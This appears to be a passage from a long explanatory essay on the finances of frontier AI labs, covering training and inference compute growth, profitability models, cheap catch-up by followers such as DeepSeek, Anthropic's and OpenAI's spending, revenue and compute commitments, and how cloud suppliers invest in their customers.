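Labs use more of their R&D compute for experiments than for final training runs, because a method that works in a small model can fail in a large one, and labs want to know before committing a billion dollars. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, gave this reason in a podcast cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*: "You want to be sure that you've algorithmically got the right thing". The size of a feasible experiment has grown quickly. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that by December 2025 one data center could do more than 20 runs a month on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023. Lee expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to do over 225 a month by the end of 2027.

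Reinforcement learning adds to the computing power a lab needs. A model attempts tasks such as math problems or software repairs, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the successful behavior more likely. The lab pays to run the model on every attempt and to adjust it afterward, and on hard problems most attempts fail. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to "big bets" on reinforcement learning, pre-training and alignment.

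Running a trained model also takes more compute than it once did. Inference takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a model that writes 10,000 tokens of intermediate reasoning before it answers needs about ten times as much compute as one that writes 1,000. Bengio and colleagues report particularly large gains from such reasoning on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science.

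Running many agents at once further multiplies the compute needed. A million copies of a model with 1 trillion parameters, fewer copies than Amodei imagined, would need 2 × 10²⁰ operations per second if each produced 100 tokens a second. That is the useful output of 500,000 H100s, or about 40% of Anthropic's estimated capacity at the end of 2025. The real requirement could be higher, because the speed at which chips read from memory usually limits text generation, or lower, because many models use only some of their parameters for each token. Still, if AGI means a workforce, a lab needs a great deal of compute to run it as well as to build it.

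The labs also use AI to do AI research, which takes compute to run both the AI and the experiments it proposes. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month. At that rate, use would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so the pace can't last long.

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of how fast compute and its main drivers are growing.

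| Quantity | Growth per year | Period or date of estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Operations to train a frontier language model | 5× (90% interval: 4× to 6×) | Since 2020 |
| Operations per dollar of hardware | 1.37× | May 2026 |
| Results per operation, from better algorithms and data | 3× | May 2026 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | Since 2024 |
| Capacity for running AI agents | 4.6× | Year to November 2026 |
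| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3× | November 2026 |

The cost of a run grows more slowly than its compute because each operation gets cheaper. At the rates in the table, a run with five times as many operations would cost about 3.6 times as much. Epoch AI found slower cost growth, 2.4 times a year, across 45 frontier models in data through 2024. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts the growth in the cost of the leading edge at 2 to 3.5 times a year.

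Compute for a single run can't keep growing fivefold a year when the computing power of new chips grows only 2.5-fold a year. The labs have outpaced supply partly because they started with a modest share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half.

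### How much training would be profitable

A lab can use a scaling law to predict how much better its next model will be, but not whether customers will pay enough for the improvement. Hao and Merrill tried to answer the second question by combining scaling laws with the standard economic theory of the firm.

Their hypothetical firm has a monopoly. It chooses the model's size N, the training data D and the number of tokens T that it sells at price p, so as to maximize profit:

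profit = pT − (6ND + 2NT)/H

H is the number of operations a dollar buys. The firm pays for training (6ND) and inference (2NT), while the data are free. Whichever of model size and data is the bottleneck determines quality, so extra text is useless without a bigger model. Each customer buys only if the model reaches some minimum quality, and γ (gamma) describes how those minimums vary across customers. At γ = −1, the price customers will pay rises in direct proportion to quality. At γ = 0, each doubling of quality adds the same amount to the price, and at higher values the returns diminish faster.

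When compute is the constraint, cheaper compute makit profitable to spend more on training. The firm wants a bigger model and more data, and because the number of operations depends on the product of model size and data, total spending rises even though each operation costs less. The upper limit on profitable spending rises in proportion to H at γ = 0, and as H to the power of 1.86 at γ = −1.

When data are the constraint, cheaper compute lowers profitable spending instead of raising it. There is a best model size for a given amount of text, and a firm that has reached it pays less for the same model as hardware improves. Profitable spending then rises roughly with the square of the available data.

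Hao and Merrill compared these limits with Epoch AI's growth rates. Profitable training spending could grow by at most 7.6 times a year at γ = −1, and by at most 4.1 times at γ = 0, which they consider a reasonable default. Training compute was growing fivefold a year, so they concluded that it was growing too fast under the default. Fivefold growth would break even at a γ of about −0.77, which means that willingness to pay hardly tails off as models improve. If hardware stopped getting cheaper, even the most generous limit would fall to 4.7. If the labs are short of data, current growth is too fast at any γ.

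The comparison mixes units, however, because the limits are in dollars and the fivefold growth is in operations. In dollars, the growth is about 3.6 times a year, which is within the default limit of 4.1. The labs' spending could still be excessive, because Hao and Merrill use a separate, stricter formula for values of γ other than zero, and the break-even value under that formula is still about −0.6. Even so, the spending looks less excessive than Hao and Merrill conclude, at least while data remain plentiful.

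The labs would probably reject the model's assumptions. Altman has written that "the socioeconomic value of linearly increasing intelligence is super-exponential", but the model assumes that demand can't grow faster than quality. The model also leaves out competition and AI that speeds up AI research, as Hao and Merrill acknowledge. OpenAI and Anthropic face competition and are betting that AI will speed up their research. The model is therefore more useful for judging AI training as an ordinary business than for judging a bet on AGI.

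### Diminishing returns and efficiency gains

Diminishing returns are built into the scaling formula, and some evidence suggests that they have become a practical problem. Grok 4 had more pre-training data than any earlier model, but evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, according to Transformer. Some people suspect that xAI lacked algorithmic improvements that its rivals had. If so, Grok 4 shows that compute alone isn't enough, but it doesn't show that more compute has stopped helping.

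The record for the largest known training run has also grown slowly since then. It roughly doubled in the 14 months between Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra, while the trend of fivefold growth per year would have produced a more than sixfold increase. Over almost the same period, the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose steeply. Unless outsiders have missed some very large runs, most of that improvement must have come from better methods and data, reinforcement learning, and more compute at inference. This weakens the case for ever-larger single runs much more than the case for buying compute, since most of the alternatives also use a lot of it.

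Frontier labs use better algorithms to build more capable models rather than to spend less on compute. If results per operation triple every year, a lab can match last year's model with a third of the compute. If it also runs five times as many operations, its effective compute grows 15-fold in a year. Some innovations also save more compute in large training runs than in small ones, which favors the labs with the biggest budgets. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of the Transformer, the design behind modern language models.

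Even a firm that cared only about profit wouldn't always spend less on training when training became more efficient. In Hao and Merrill's default case, getting more out of each token of data raises the most profitable training budget, while getting more out of each parameter lowers it.

### DeepSeek and cheap catch-up

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. It came close to OpenAI's o1 on some tests, and AI-related shares fell sharply. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, compared with a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. At the speed and price used earlier, those runs would cost about $5.6 million and $56 million, excluding experiments and salaries. If a follower can nearly match the leader's result within months for a tenth of the price, the leader's spending looks hard to justify.

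Followers have an advantage because they already know what works, which leaders had to spend money to find out. After OpenAI released o1, several labs built reasoning models within months, some with several times less compute. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, although they had little public information. But leaders can copy followers too, especially those that publish their methods. Epoch AI doubts that copying ideas could make up for a tenfold difference in compute, which is roughly the gap many Chinese labs face. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

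Distillation helps followers more. A developer collects a large number of answers from a stronger model and trains its own model on them. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1. Anthropic has accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from it.

Distillation works less well as the student model gets smaller. On GPQA, a test of advanced science questions, R1 scored 71.5%. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap by several times but doesn't close it.

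Evidence from 2026 on whether followers still trail is mixed. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, is open-weight like R1, meaning anyone can download its parameters. Matsuoka describes it as equal to or better than the leading proprietary models on benchmarks of long coding and agent tasks, at about a sixth of the price. But developers can tune a model to well-known benchmarks, and distilled models may be especially prone to this.

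British and American government evaluators found a clearer gap in July, when they tested Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 on hacking tasks. Woodward and Rogoyski report that K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in across 41 software vulnerabilities, while the best closed models averaged about 20. On a simulated corporate network, K3 completed the full attack once in ten attempts, and the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. The evaluators had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards, so the results compare underlying ability, not the products customers get. In October, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight model lagged by six to seven months in cyber capabilities.

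The followers' shortage of compute won't end soon. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues reported in August 2026 that Google alone probably has four times as many AI chips as all of China's companies combined. In November, Epoch AI estimated that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia had 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data center.

### Going first and following

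Matsuoka estimates the cost of leading and the cost of following separately. On his assumptions, a frontier run that costs $1.5 billion in 2026 would cost $18 billion by 2030, or $38 billion if memory chips remain scarce. Matching the previous frontier now costs about a fortieth as much as a frontier run, and that cost would fall toward $5 million by 2030. These are scenarios, and the cost of leading depends heavily on how fast the labs scale up. Matsuoka assumes that frontier compute grows by a factor of 2.5 each year. At the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI has measured since 2020, a frontier run in 2030 would cost nearly $300 billion by the same calculation.

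The $5 million is only part of the cost of following the leaders. It pays for reinforcement learning and distillation on top of an open-weight model that another developer has already trained and given away. Followers also depend on access to the leaders' best models, and they would lose much of what they learn from if the leaders kept those models to themselves or to selected customers.

A company that wants to sell a good, cheap product may only need to follow the leading labs. Frontier scale also becomes common quite fast. In February 2025, Grok 3 became the first model known to have been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. A leader therefore has limited time to charge extra for being ahead.

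The labs that aim for AGI have another reason to try to get there first. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, the lab with the best models and the most chips can run more AI systems as researchers to develop the next model. Epoch AI thinks this could widen the leaders' advantage even if the compute gap stayed the same. In April 2026 it judged that the speedup was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive. Anthropic, which plans to use AI to build better AI, is assuming that the speedup will become decisive.

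Labs need billions of dollars per training run mainly because they want to reach AGI before anyone else. A lab willing to get there a year later could develop its models for far less, provided it could copy the leaders' work. It would save much less on running them, because a million copies of a model need the same number of chips no matter who trained it.

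## What a frontier lab spends and earns

A frontier lab spends most of its money on R&D compute, inference and staff. Labs rarely publish the breakdown, but Epoch AI has assembled figures for MiniMax, Z.ai (Zhipu AI's name abroad) and Anthropic. MiniMax and Z.ai listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish detailed accounts. The figures for Anthropic are less certain because Epoch AI took them from press reports, including one on the company's projections in December 2025.

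| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4,500 million | $53 million | $27 million |
| Total expenses | $9,700 million | $314 million | $312 million |
| R&D compute | $4,100 million (42% of expenses) | $142 million (45%) | $183 million (59%) |
| Inference | $2,700 million (28%) | $38 million (12%) | $9 million (3%) |
| Staff | $2,900 million (30%), including other costs | $48 million (15%) | $72 million (23%) |
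| Other | Counted under staff | $86 million (27%) | $48 million (15%) |

R&D compute was the largest expense at all three companies. All three earned more from customers than they spent on inference. Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying for inference, was 40%. The companies' losses came from developing models. R&D compute alone cost Anthropic nearly as much as its revenue, and it cost Z.ai almost seven times its revenue.

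### Final runs and everything before them

The final training run, which produces the model a lab releases, accounts for a small part of what the lab spends on R&D compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put its share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released.

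For the two Chinese labs, Denain and Wu took R&D compute spending from the listing documents, which was $141 million at MiniMax in the year to September 2025 and $216 million at Z.ai in the year to June 2025. Because labs pay for a model months before releasing it, Denain and Wu compared this spending with the models released one quarter later. They estimated how many operations each model took to train and converted that number into dollars with the usual cost formula. They assumed $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour and a utilization of 15% to 35% in pre-training, less in reinforcement learning. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values from these ranges to see how much the result varied. The OpenAI figure comes from an earlier Epoch AI estimate, in which about $500 million of $5 billion went to final runs.

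Three companies are a very small sample, and a single model can change a company's result. MiniMax's video generator, Hailuo 02, may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, final runs' share of MiniMax's spending drops to 12.2%, but that figure is too low because the total still includes the research behind those models. Denain and Wu also measured spending rather than operations, and chips sit idle more often during experiments, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending. Still, the share would have to more than double at MiniMax and rise fivefold at OpenAI for final runs to make up half.

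Denain and Wu also looked for signs that followers save on experiments by learning from the leaders. If they do, final training runs should take up a larger share of their budgets. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai doesn't, and Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

The cost of a final training run is therefore a poor guide to the cost of developing a model. At OpenAI's 2024 ratio of R&D compute spending to final-run spending, a $1.4 billion run, roughly the figure for GPT-6 Astra, would correspond to nearly $15 billion of R&D compute.

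### OpenAI and Anthropic side by side

OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and took in $13 billion, according to Financial Times figures reported in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). Revenue exceeded the company's $10 billion target. About $19 billion of the spending went to research and development and nearly $6 billion to sales and marketing. The remaining $9 billion or so covered everything else, including running the models.

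Compute probably made up about half of the total. According to Epoch AI, Greg Brockman testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the previous year's amount, so it must have spent around $17 billion in 2025. If research took half of that, more than half of the $19 billion R&D budget went to something other than compute, presumably mostly researchers' pay.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
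|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2025 | $13 billion | About $4.5 billion |
| Spending in 2025 | $34 billion | About $9.7 billion |
| Spending per dollar of revenue | $2.60 | $2.20 |
| Compute spending in 2025 | About $17 billion | About $6.8 billion |
| Annualized revenue, summer 2026 | Over $40 billion | $65 billion |
| Compute spending in 2026 | $50 billion planned | Nearly $40 billion a year at the third-quarter rate |

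*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) gives the annualized figures, which extrapolate recent revenue to a full year. They exaggerate Anthropic's lead. When a customer buys access to a model through a cloud company's platform, OpenAI counts only its own share as revenue, while Anthropic counts the whole price. Even so, Anthropic's position had changed a great deal since 2025. OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026, which doesn't include salaries, was higher than its annualized revenue in August.

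Anthropic's prospectus gives more detail on 2026. In the second quarter, the company made an operating profit of $974 million on revenue of $11.6 billion. In the third quarter, revenue rose to $17.0 billion but expenses rose to $17.5 billion, leaving an operating loss of $567 million, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Anthropic attributed the loss to $5.0 billion of compute bought on short-term contracts, which cost much more than multi-year ones, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation matching program, as quoted by Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Without the non-cash charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The short-term contracts were a real expense and made up about half of the quarter's compute bill.

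Anthropic's net loss was far larger, at $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but $94 billion of that was an accounting adjustment, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Anthropic had raised money by issuing convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. As the company became more valuable, so did the notes, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss to the company even though it pays out no cash.

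### Cash in hand and bills until 2045

Tully (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion more cash than they used in the first half of 2026, and that the company spent only $482 million on buildings and equipment. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. In November it sold another $79 billion of stock, largely because of its commitments to make future payments.

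Anthropic left the total of these commitments blank in its October prospectus, so readers made their own estimates by adding up different contracts. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, estimated $542 billion to $567 billion, and Mowshowitz estimated roughly $800 billion. An amendment a week later put the total at $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure, and another on November 10 raised it to $900.9 billion. The total may rise further, because the first amendment excluded another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

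EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic is due to pay $70.7 billion in the twelve months from the end of September 2026, a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, and almost all of the rest between 2031 and 2045. After the first year, payments will therefore average about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030, compared with revenue equivalent to $68 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026.

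Signing commitments like these doesn't reduce a company's cash flow. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, explains that Anthropic pays Google, Amazon and Microsoft only as they deliver the capacity. Positive cash flow in 2026 thus means that customers paid enough to cover the compute Anthropic was using that year, much of which it had ordered when it was smaller. The commitments are for the compute it expects to need when it is several times larger. Tully calculated that about 70% of the contracts in the October filing, by value, could not be canceled.

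Dario Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in early 2026 that a lab has to guess its revenue a year or two ahead, because building or reserving a data center takes that long. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold each year and stood at about $10 billion on an annual basis. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027. But if Anthropic bought $1 trillion a year of compute, he said, revenue of $800 billion would bankrupt it, and so would growth that arrived a year late.

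Buying too little compute is also expensive, as the $5.0 billion of short-term compute showed. Amodei has said that a lab without enough capacity can lose customers to competitors. According to EconoTimes, he balances the risks of buying too much and too little by planning around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which Anthropic expects to beat about nine times out of ten.

Anthropic is also taking on costs that cloud companies used to bear. A one-gigawatt data center typically costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. When a lab rents a data center, the owner pays most of the up-front cost. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, Anthropic will equip some data centers itself while partners provide the site and the power. The company expects to spend less this way in the long run, but it needs more capital at the start.

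### Profitable models, unprofitable company

Amodei argues that a lab can lose money even if every model it makes is profitable. In his illustration, a model costs $1 billion to train. The next year it brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, which leaves a profit of $2 billion after training costs. But the lab also spends $10 billion that year training the next model, so it loses $7 billion for the year.

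The table extends the idea over five years with smaller cost increases. Each model sells for one year, brings in four times its training cost, and costs as much to run as to train. Until year 5, each new model costs four times as much to train as the one before.

| Year | Cost of training the next model ($ billion) | Revenue from the current model ($ billion) | Inference ($ billion) | Company's profit or loss ($ billion) |
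|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model A: 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | Model B: 4 | Model A: 4 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | Model C: 16 | Model B: 16 | 4 | −4 |
| 4 | Model D: 64 | Model C: 64 | 16 | −16 |
| 5 | Model E: 64 | Model D: 256 | 64 | +128 |

Over their lives, models A, B and C make profits of $2 billion, $8 billion and $32 billion. Yet by the end of year 4 the company has lost $22 billion, because it has paid for model D but has not yet sold it. Investors have to cover that loss. In year 5 the cost of training stops rising, and the company makes $128 billion.

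If T is the cost of training the current model and the next one costs g times as much, the company's result for the year is:

4T − T − gT = (3 − g)T

The lab breaks even when g is 3. If training costs grow faster than that, it loses money, and its losses increase with its size.

The example depends on model D selling four times as well as model C. If it sells no better, revenue in year 5 is $64 billion, inference costs $16 billion, and the lab never recovers model D's training cost. If the lab has also committed $256 billion to model E, expecting growth to continue, it loses $208 billion that year.

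Whether real models are profitable depends partly on which costs are counted. Final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, so a model could easily earn back the cost of its final run but fall far short of covering the experiments behind it. A stricter test compares the cost of all the R&D compute a lab uses in one year with what the lab earns the next. OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024. In 2025, its revenue exceeded its inference costs, which were probably about $8 billion, by about $5 billion, so it came close to breaking even before salaries and marketing. Anthropic did much better a year later. Its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 alone exceeded its total compute costs, including research, by $6 billion, which is more than it spent on R&D compute in all of 2025.

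Patel objected that the profit on a single model is somewhat theoretical, because a lab that stopped training would be profitable for perhaps two months before rivals had better models and customers moved to them. Amodei agreed that training the next model is part of the business. But he argued that training costs can't keep multiplying forever, because the economy won't grow threefold each year, and that labs will be profitable once the increase levels off. He also expects only a few firms to remain at the frontier, too few for competition to wipe out their margins.

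### How fast models and chips lose value

A trained model doesn't wear out, so it loses value only when buyers can get something better. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) measured how quickly that happens on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to nearly every major model and switch between them by changing one line of text. The paper used archived web pages and other records to reconstruct weekly sales of 358 model versions between February 2024 and October 2026. It tracked each version's share of the marketplace's revenue from about the fifth week, to give developers time to adopt it.

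The typical frontier version lost half its share within twelve weeks and three quarters within twenty. After a year it had about 4% left. By comparison, the depreciation rate for software in the US national accounts is 33% to 55% a year. The half-life of a frontier version's share was nine weeks in programming, which makes up half of the marketplace's classified traffic, and seven months in role-play. In translation, frontier versions didn't lose share.

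These percentages describe shares of a market that was growing about twelvefold a year, so a model that lost 96% of its share did not lose 96% of its revenue. Among frontier versions still on sale after a year, the median decline in revenue was 8%. That figure makes the models look better than they were, because OpenRouter's revenue grew faster than the big labs' own. If the market had grown only as fast as the labs' revenue, revenue per version would have fallen by 67% to 78%.

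Newer models from rival companies took about four fifths of the lost share. A developer's own newer models took a tenth to a third, depending on how the estimate treats substitution between them, and price cuts explained almost none of the decline. Zhang and colleagues found that a simple rule predicts the speed well on average:

rate of decline = sensitivity of demand to capability × growth in rivals' capability

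A lab with an excellent model can therefore still lose its customers, and how quickly depends on its competitors. But some of the capability it paid for carries over into later versions. Zhang and colleagues estimate that this capability loses roughly 40% to 50% of its value a year, much less than the versions themselves lose.

OpenRouter's customers are unusually willing to switch models. Companies that have built a model into their internal systems probably switch more slowly, and OpenRouter doesn't cover large negotiated contracts. Users of consumer apps may switch as fast or faster, because a lab usually moves them to a new model on the day it is released. The twelve-week half-life best describes the business a lab can easily lose. Anthropic has a lot of this business because it earns most of its revenue from usage rather than subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's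 1,127% revenue surge* (2026).

Chips last much longer. Their owners usually write off the cost over five or six years, though investors dispute whether the chips stay useful for that long. Operations per dollar of hardware increase by about 37% a year, so a chip valued only on its price per operation would lose about 27% of its value each year and be worth about a fifth of its original price after five years. The shortage of compute has kept old chips more valuable than that. If the shortage ended, the chips' owners would lose money, and so would any lab that had agreed to rent them for years at the old price.

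### If revenue growth slows

OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. According to You and Bye, much of this may have come from coding agents becoming good enough for everyday use, in which case growth could slow once most of the likely customers have them. OpenAI's annual growth similarly fell from more than tenfold to threefold after ChatGPT. Mature technology companies grow by 20% to 30% a year.

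Anthropic's growth has already slowed, from 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third. At the slower rate, revenue would still more than quadruple in a year. Price cuts and contract discounts cost the company about $600 million in revenue between the two quarters.

When demand slows, a lab's profits fall before its costs do, because the lab has already bought its compute. Amodei gave Patel the example of a lab that spends $100 billion a year on compute. It uses half to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, and half for research, which leaves a profit of $50 billion. If customers bought only $90 billion worth, serving them would take $30 billion of compute. The lab would have $70 billion of compute for research, more than it had planned, and would lose $10 billion. Amodei said that a lab makes a profit when it has underestimated demand and a loss when it has overestimated it.

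Anthropic could survive a long pause in growth. Suppose its revenue stayed at $68 billion a year, it signed no new contracts, and its costs other than compute remained at about $22 billion a year, the third-quarter rate without the donation charges. By the end of 2030 it would have taken in about $288 billion and spent about $545 billion, a gap of $257 billion. Its reserves are about $226 billion, made up of the $146.6 billion it had at the end of September and $79.4 billion from the listing after subtracting what went to existing shareholders. It would therefore run out of money some time in 2030. Average revenue of $75 billion a year, about a tenth above the current level, would get it to the end of that year. These rough figures leave out the additional payments of $150 billion or more, but they support Amodei's claim that the company has bought cautiously relative to what it expects.

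Anthropic faces a greater danger from commitments it has yet to make. To keep its compute growing fourfold a year, it will have to sign much larger contracts, again before it knows whether customers will pay for the capacity. A fall in revenue would also be much harder to survive than a pause in growth, and Kahn stresses how easily the company's customers can leave.

The effect of a slowdown also depends on whether it hits one lab or all of them. If one lab falls behind while others keep improving, its models lose customers quickly, and it has to spend more on research just as it earns less. If progress slows for everyone, the rule that Zhang and colleagues found implies that models would keep their customers for longer. Labs could then stop increasing what they spend on training, as in year 5 of the example. But they might not keep the savings, because cheaper followers would have time to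 catch up. The price of a given level of capability has already been falling by about 70% a year, mainly because new models enter the market.

A slowdown would affect OpenAI sooner. It planned to spend more on compute in 2026 than its annualized revenue in August, so it relies on investors for part of its current bills as well as its future ones.

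## Who supplies the money and what they ask for

The groups that finance frontier labs have changed as the sums have grown. OpenAI began with money from donors. Venture capital funds, cloud and chip companies, sovereign wealth funds, lenders and finally the public came later, roughly in that order. Most of these later groups still provide money, and Anthropic raised funds from nearly all of them in 2026 alone.

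### Donors and venture capital

OpenAI's original donors got no financial stake in it, though two of them, Altman and Musk, had influence as co-chairs. Donors don't profit if the lab becomes valuable, and few people will give away billions.

A venture capital fund buys shares in young companies, expecting a few big successes to pay for many failures. It often asks for a board seat and for preferred stock, whose holders get their money back before ordinary shareholders if the company fails. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX made a similar investment in Anthropic in 2021, acquiring a stake of roughly 8%. After FTX collapsed, its bankruptcy estate sold shares from that stake to institutional investors in 2024 for a reported $884 million, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. FTX's creditors could benefit from Anthropic's success only because FTX had bought shares rather than donating money.

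Few venture funds have as much as $10 billion to invest, which is about what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026. Cloud companies have far more, and they can get back some of what they invest when the labs buy computing from them.

### How a supplier invests in its own customer

Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a lab that then spends the same amount in the company's data centers.

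1. The cloud company pays $10 billion and receives shares worth $10 billion. It has swapped one asset for another, so its reported profit doesn't change.
2. The lab signs a contract to buy $10 billion of computing over several years.
3. The lab pays as the cloud company delivers the capacity. The company reports $10 billion of revenue and, if the computing costs $6 billion to provide, a profit of $4 billion.
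4. If later investors pay more for the lab's shares, the cloud company can also report a gain on its own.

The cloud company gets its $10 billion back and spends only the $6 billion that the computing costs to provide. In effect, it has bought the shares at a 40% discount and paid in computing. If the lab fails, the company loses $6 billion, even though it reported a $4 billion profit on the computing. The discount disappears when capacity is scarce, because the company could have sold the same computing to another customer for $10 billion.

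Amazon also both invests in Anthropic and sells to it, but Anthropic's purchases are much larger than Amazon's investment. Amazon invested $8.0 billion through convertible notes between 2023 and 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) puts its total investment at $18 billion by October 2026. Under an agreement signed in April, Amazon will provide up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for the computing capacity it takes from Amazon. Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026) cites the prospectus for these terms.

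In return, Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. If it spends less, it must pay the difference. Even all $33 billion from Amazon would cover only 30% of the minimum, so Anthropic will need customers or other investors to pay for the rest.

Amazon also got a large share of Anthropic's value, but no votes. The two companies agreed to cap its ownership at 12%, although Amazon can waive the limit. Because of the cap, $6.2 billion of the older notes have not yet converted into shares. The notes bear no interest, but because they can be converted, Anthropic valued them at $130.5 billion at the end of September and Amazon valued them at $146.2 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*. Amazon estimated that its whole holding was worth $238.7 billion on paper, more than twice what Anthropic has promised to spend under its contract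 with Amazon.

Amazon buys Anthropic's models, so it owes Anthropic money under some of their commercial agreements. When the notes fall due, Amazon can recover the loan by deducting it from what it owes.

Google and Microsoft have similar arrangements. The table combines figures from Zinner, Sean and Fortune (2026), and leaves out what Google invested before 2026.

| Supplier | Money invested or promised | Anthropic's minimum purchases | Investment as a share of purchases | How Anthropic can get out |
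|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $18 billion, plus up to $15 billion | $110.0 billion by April 2036 | Up to 30% | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix it |
| Google | $10 billion, plus up to $20 billion | $121.3 billion by July 2033 | Up to 25% | Only if Google does the same |
| Microsoft | $5 billion | $44.9 billion by June 2033 | 11% | After a breach by Microsoft, or for capacity it hasn't delivered |

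Google's further $20 billion depends partly on Anthropic's revenue. If Anthropic misses certain targets, Google can defer the money, possibly when the lab needs it most. Google owns about 14% of the company, and its stake is capped at just under 15%.

Chip companies make such deals too. AMD agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and to sell it tens of billions of dollars' worth of servers, according to ARY News' *AMD to sell Anthropic tens of billions in AI servers*.

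The suppliers' nonvoting shares in Anthropic, called Class N stock, generally become ordinary voting stock if a supplier sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, according to Anthropic's prospectus. OpenAI gave Microsoft more, including rights to its technology and a period as its exclusive cloud provider. Anthropic buys from all three of the largest cloud companies, so none of them has exclusivity.

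### Renting from a competitor

Anthropic also rents computing capacity from SpaceX, whose Grok models compete with Claude. Cape Fear Advisors reported that SpaceX's prospectus described a contract worth $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at two sites, Colossus and Colossus II. Either company could cancel with 90 days' notice. If the contract ran for its full term, SpaceX would receive about $45 billion.

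The two companies have since enlarged the deal. Zinner reports that Anthropic could pay up to $120.5 billion over terms that extend into 2029, at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity. Neither side can cancel during initial periods that end in January and March 2027. After that, the 90-day rule applies again.

This is an ordinary sale, and SpaceX is not investing in Anthropic to help pay for it. Both companies have reasons to do business with a rival. SpaceX has built more capacity than its own models need, and Cape Fear Advisors calculated that Anthropic's annual commitment equals 63% of SpaceX's revenue. Anthropic gets a large number of chips quickly and can leave this deal much more easily than its deal with Amazon. Three months' notice at the full rate would cost about $9 billion, a small fraction of $120.5 billion.

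The same clause lets SpaceX, a competitor, take the chips back within three months. Anthropic would then have to find replacements on the short-term market, where it paid much higher prices in the third quarter of 2026. Its contracts with Amazon and Google protect it better against losing capacity, but it must keep paying for that capacity if demand falls. Anthropic also pays SpaceX more than $1 billion a month, which SpaceX can spend on developing Grok.

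### Sovereign funds and lenders

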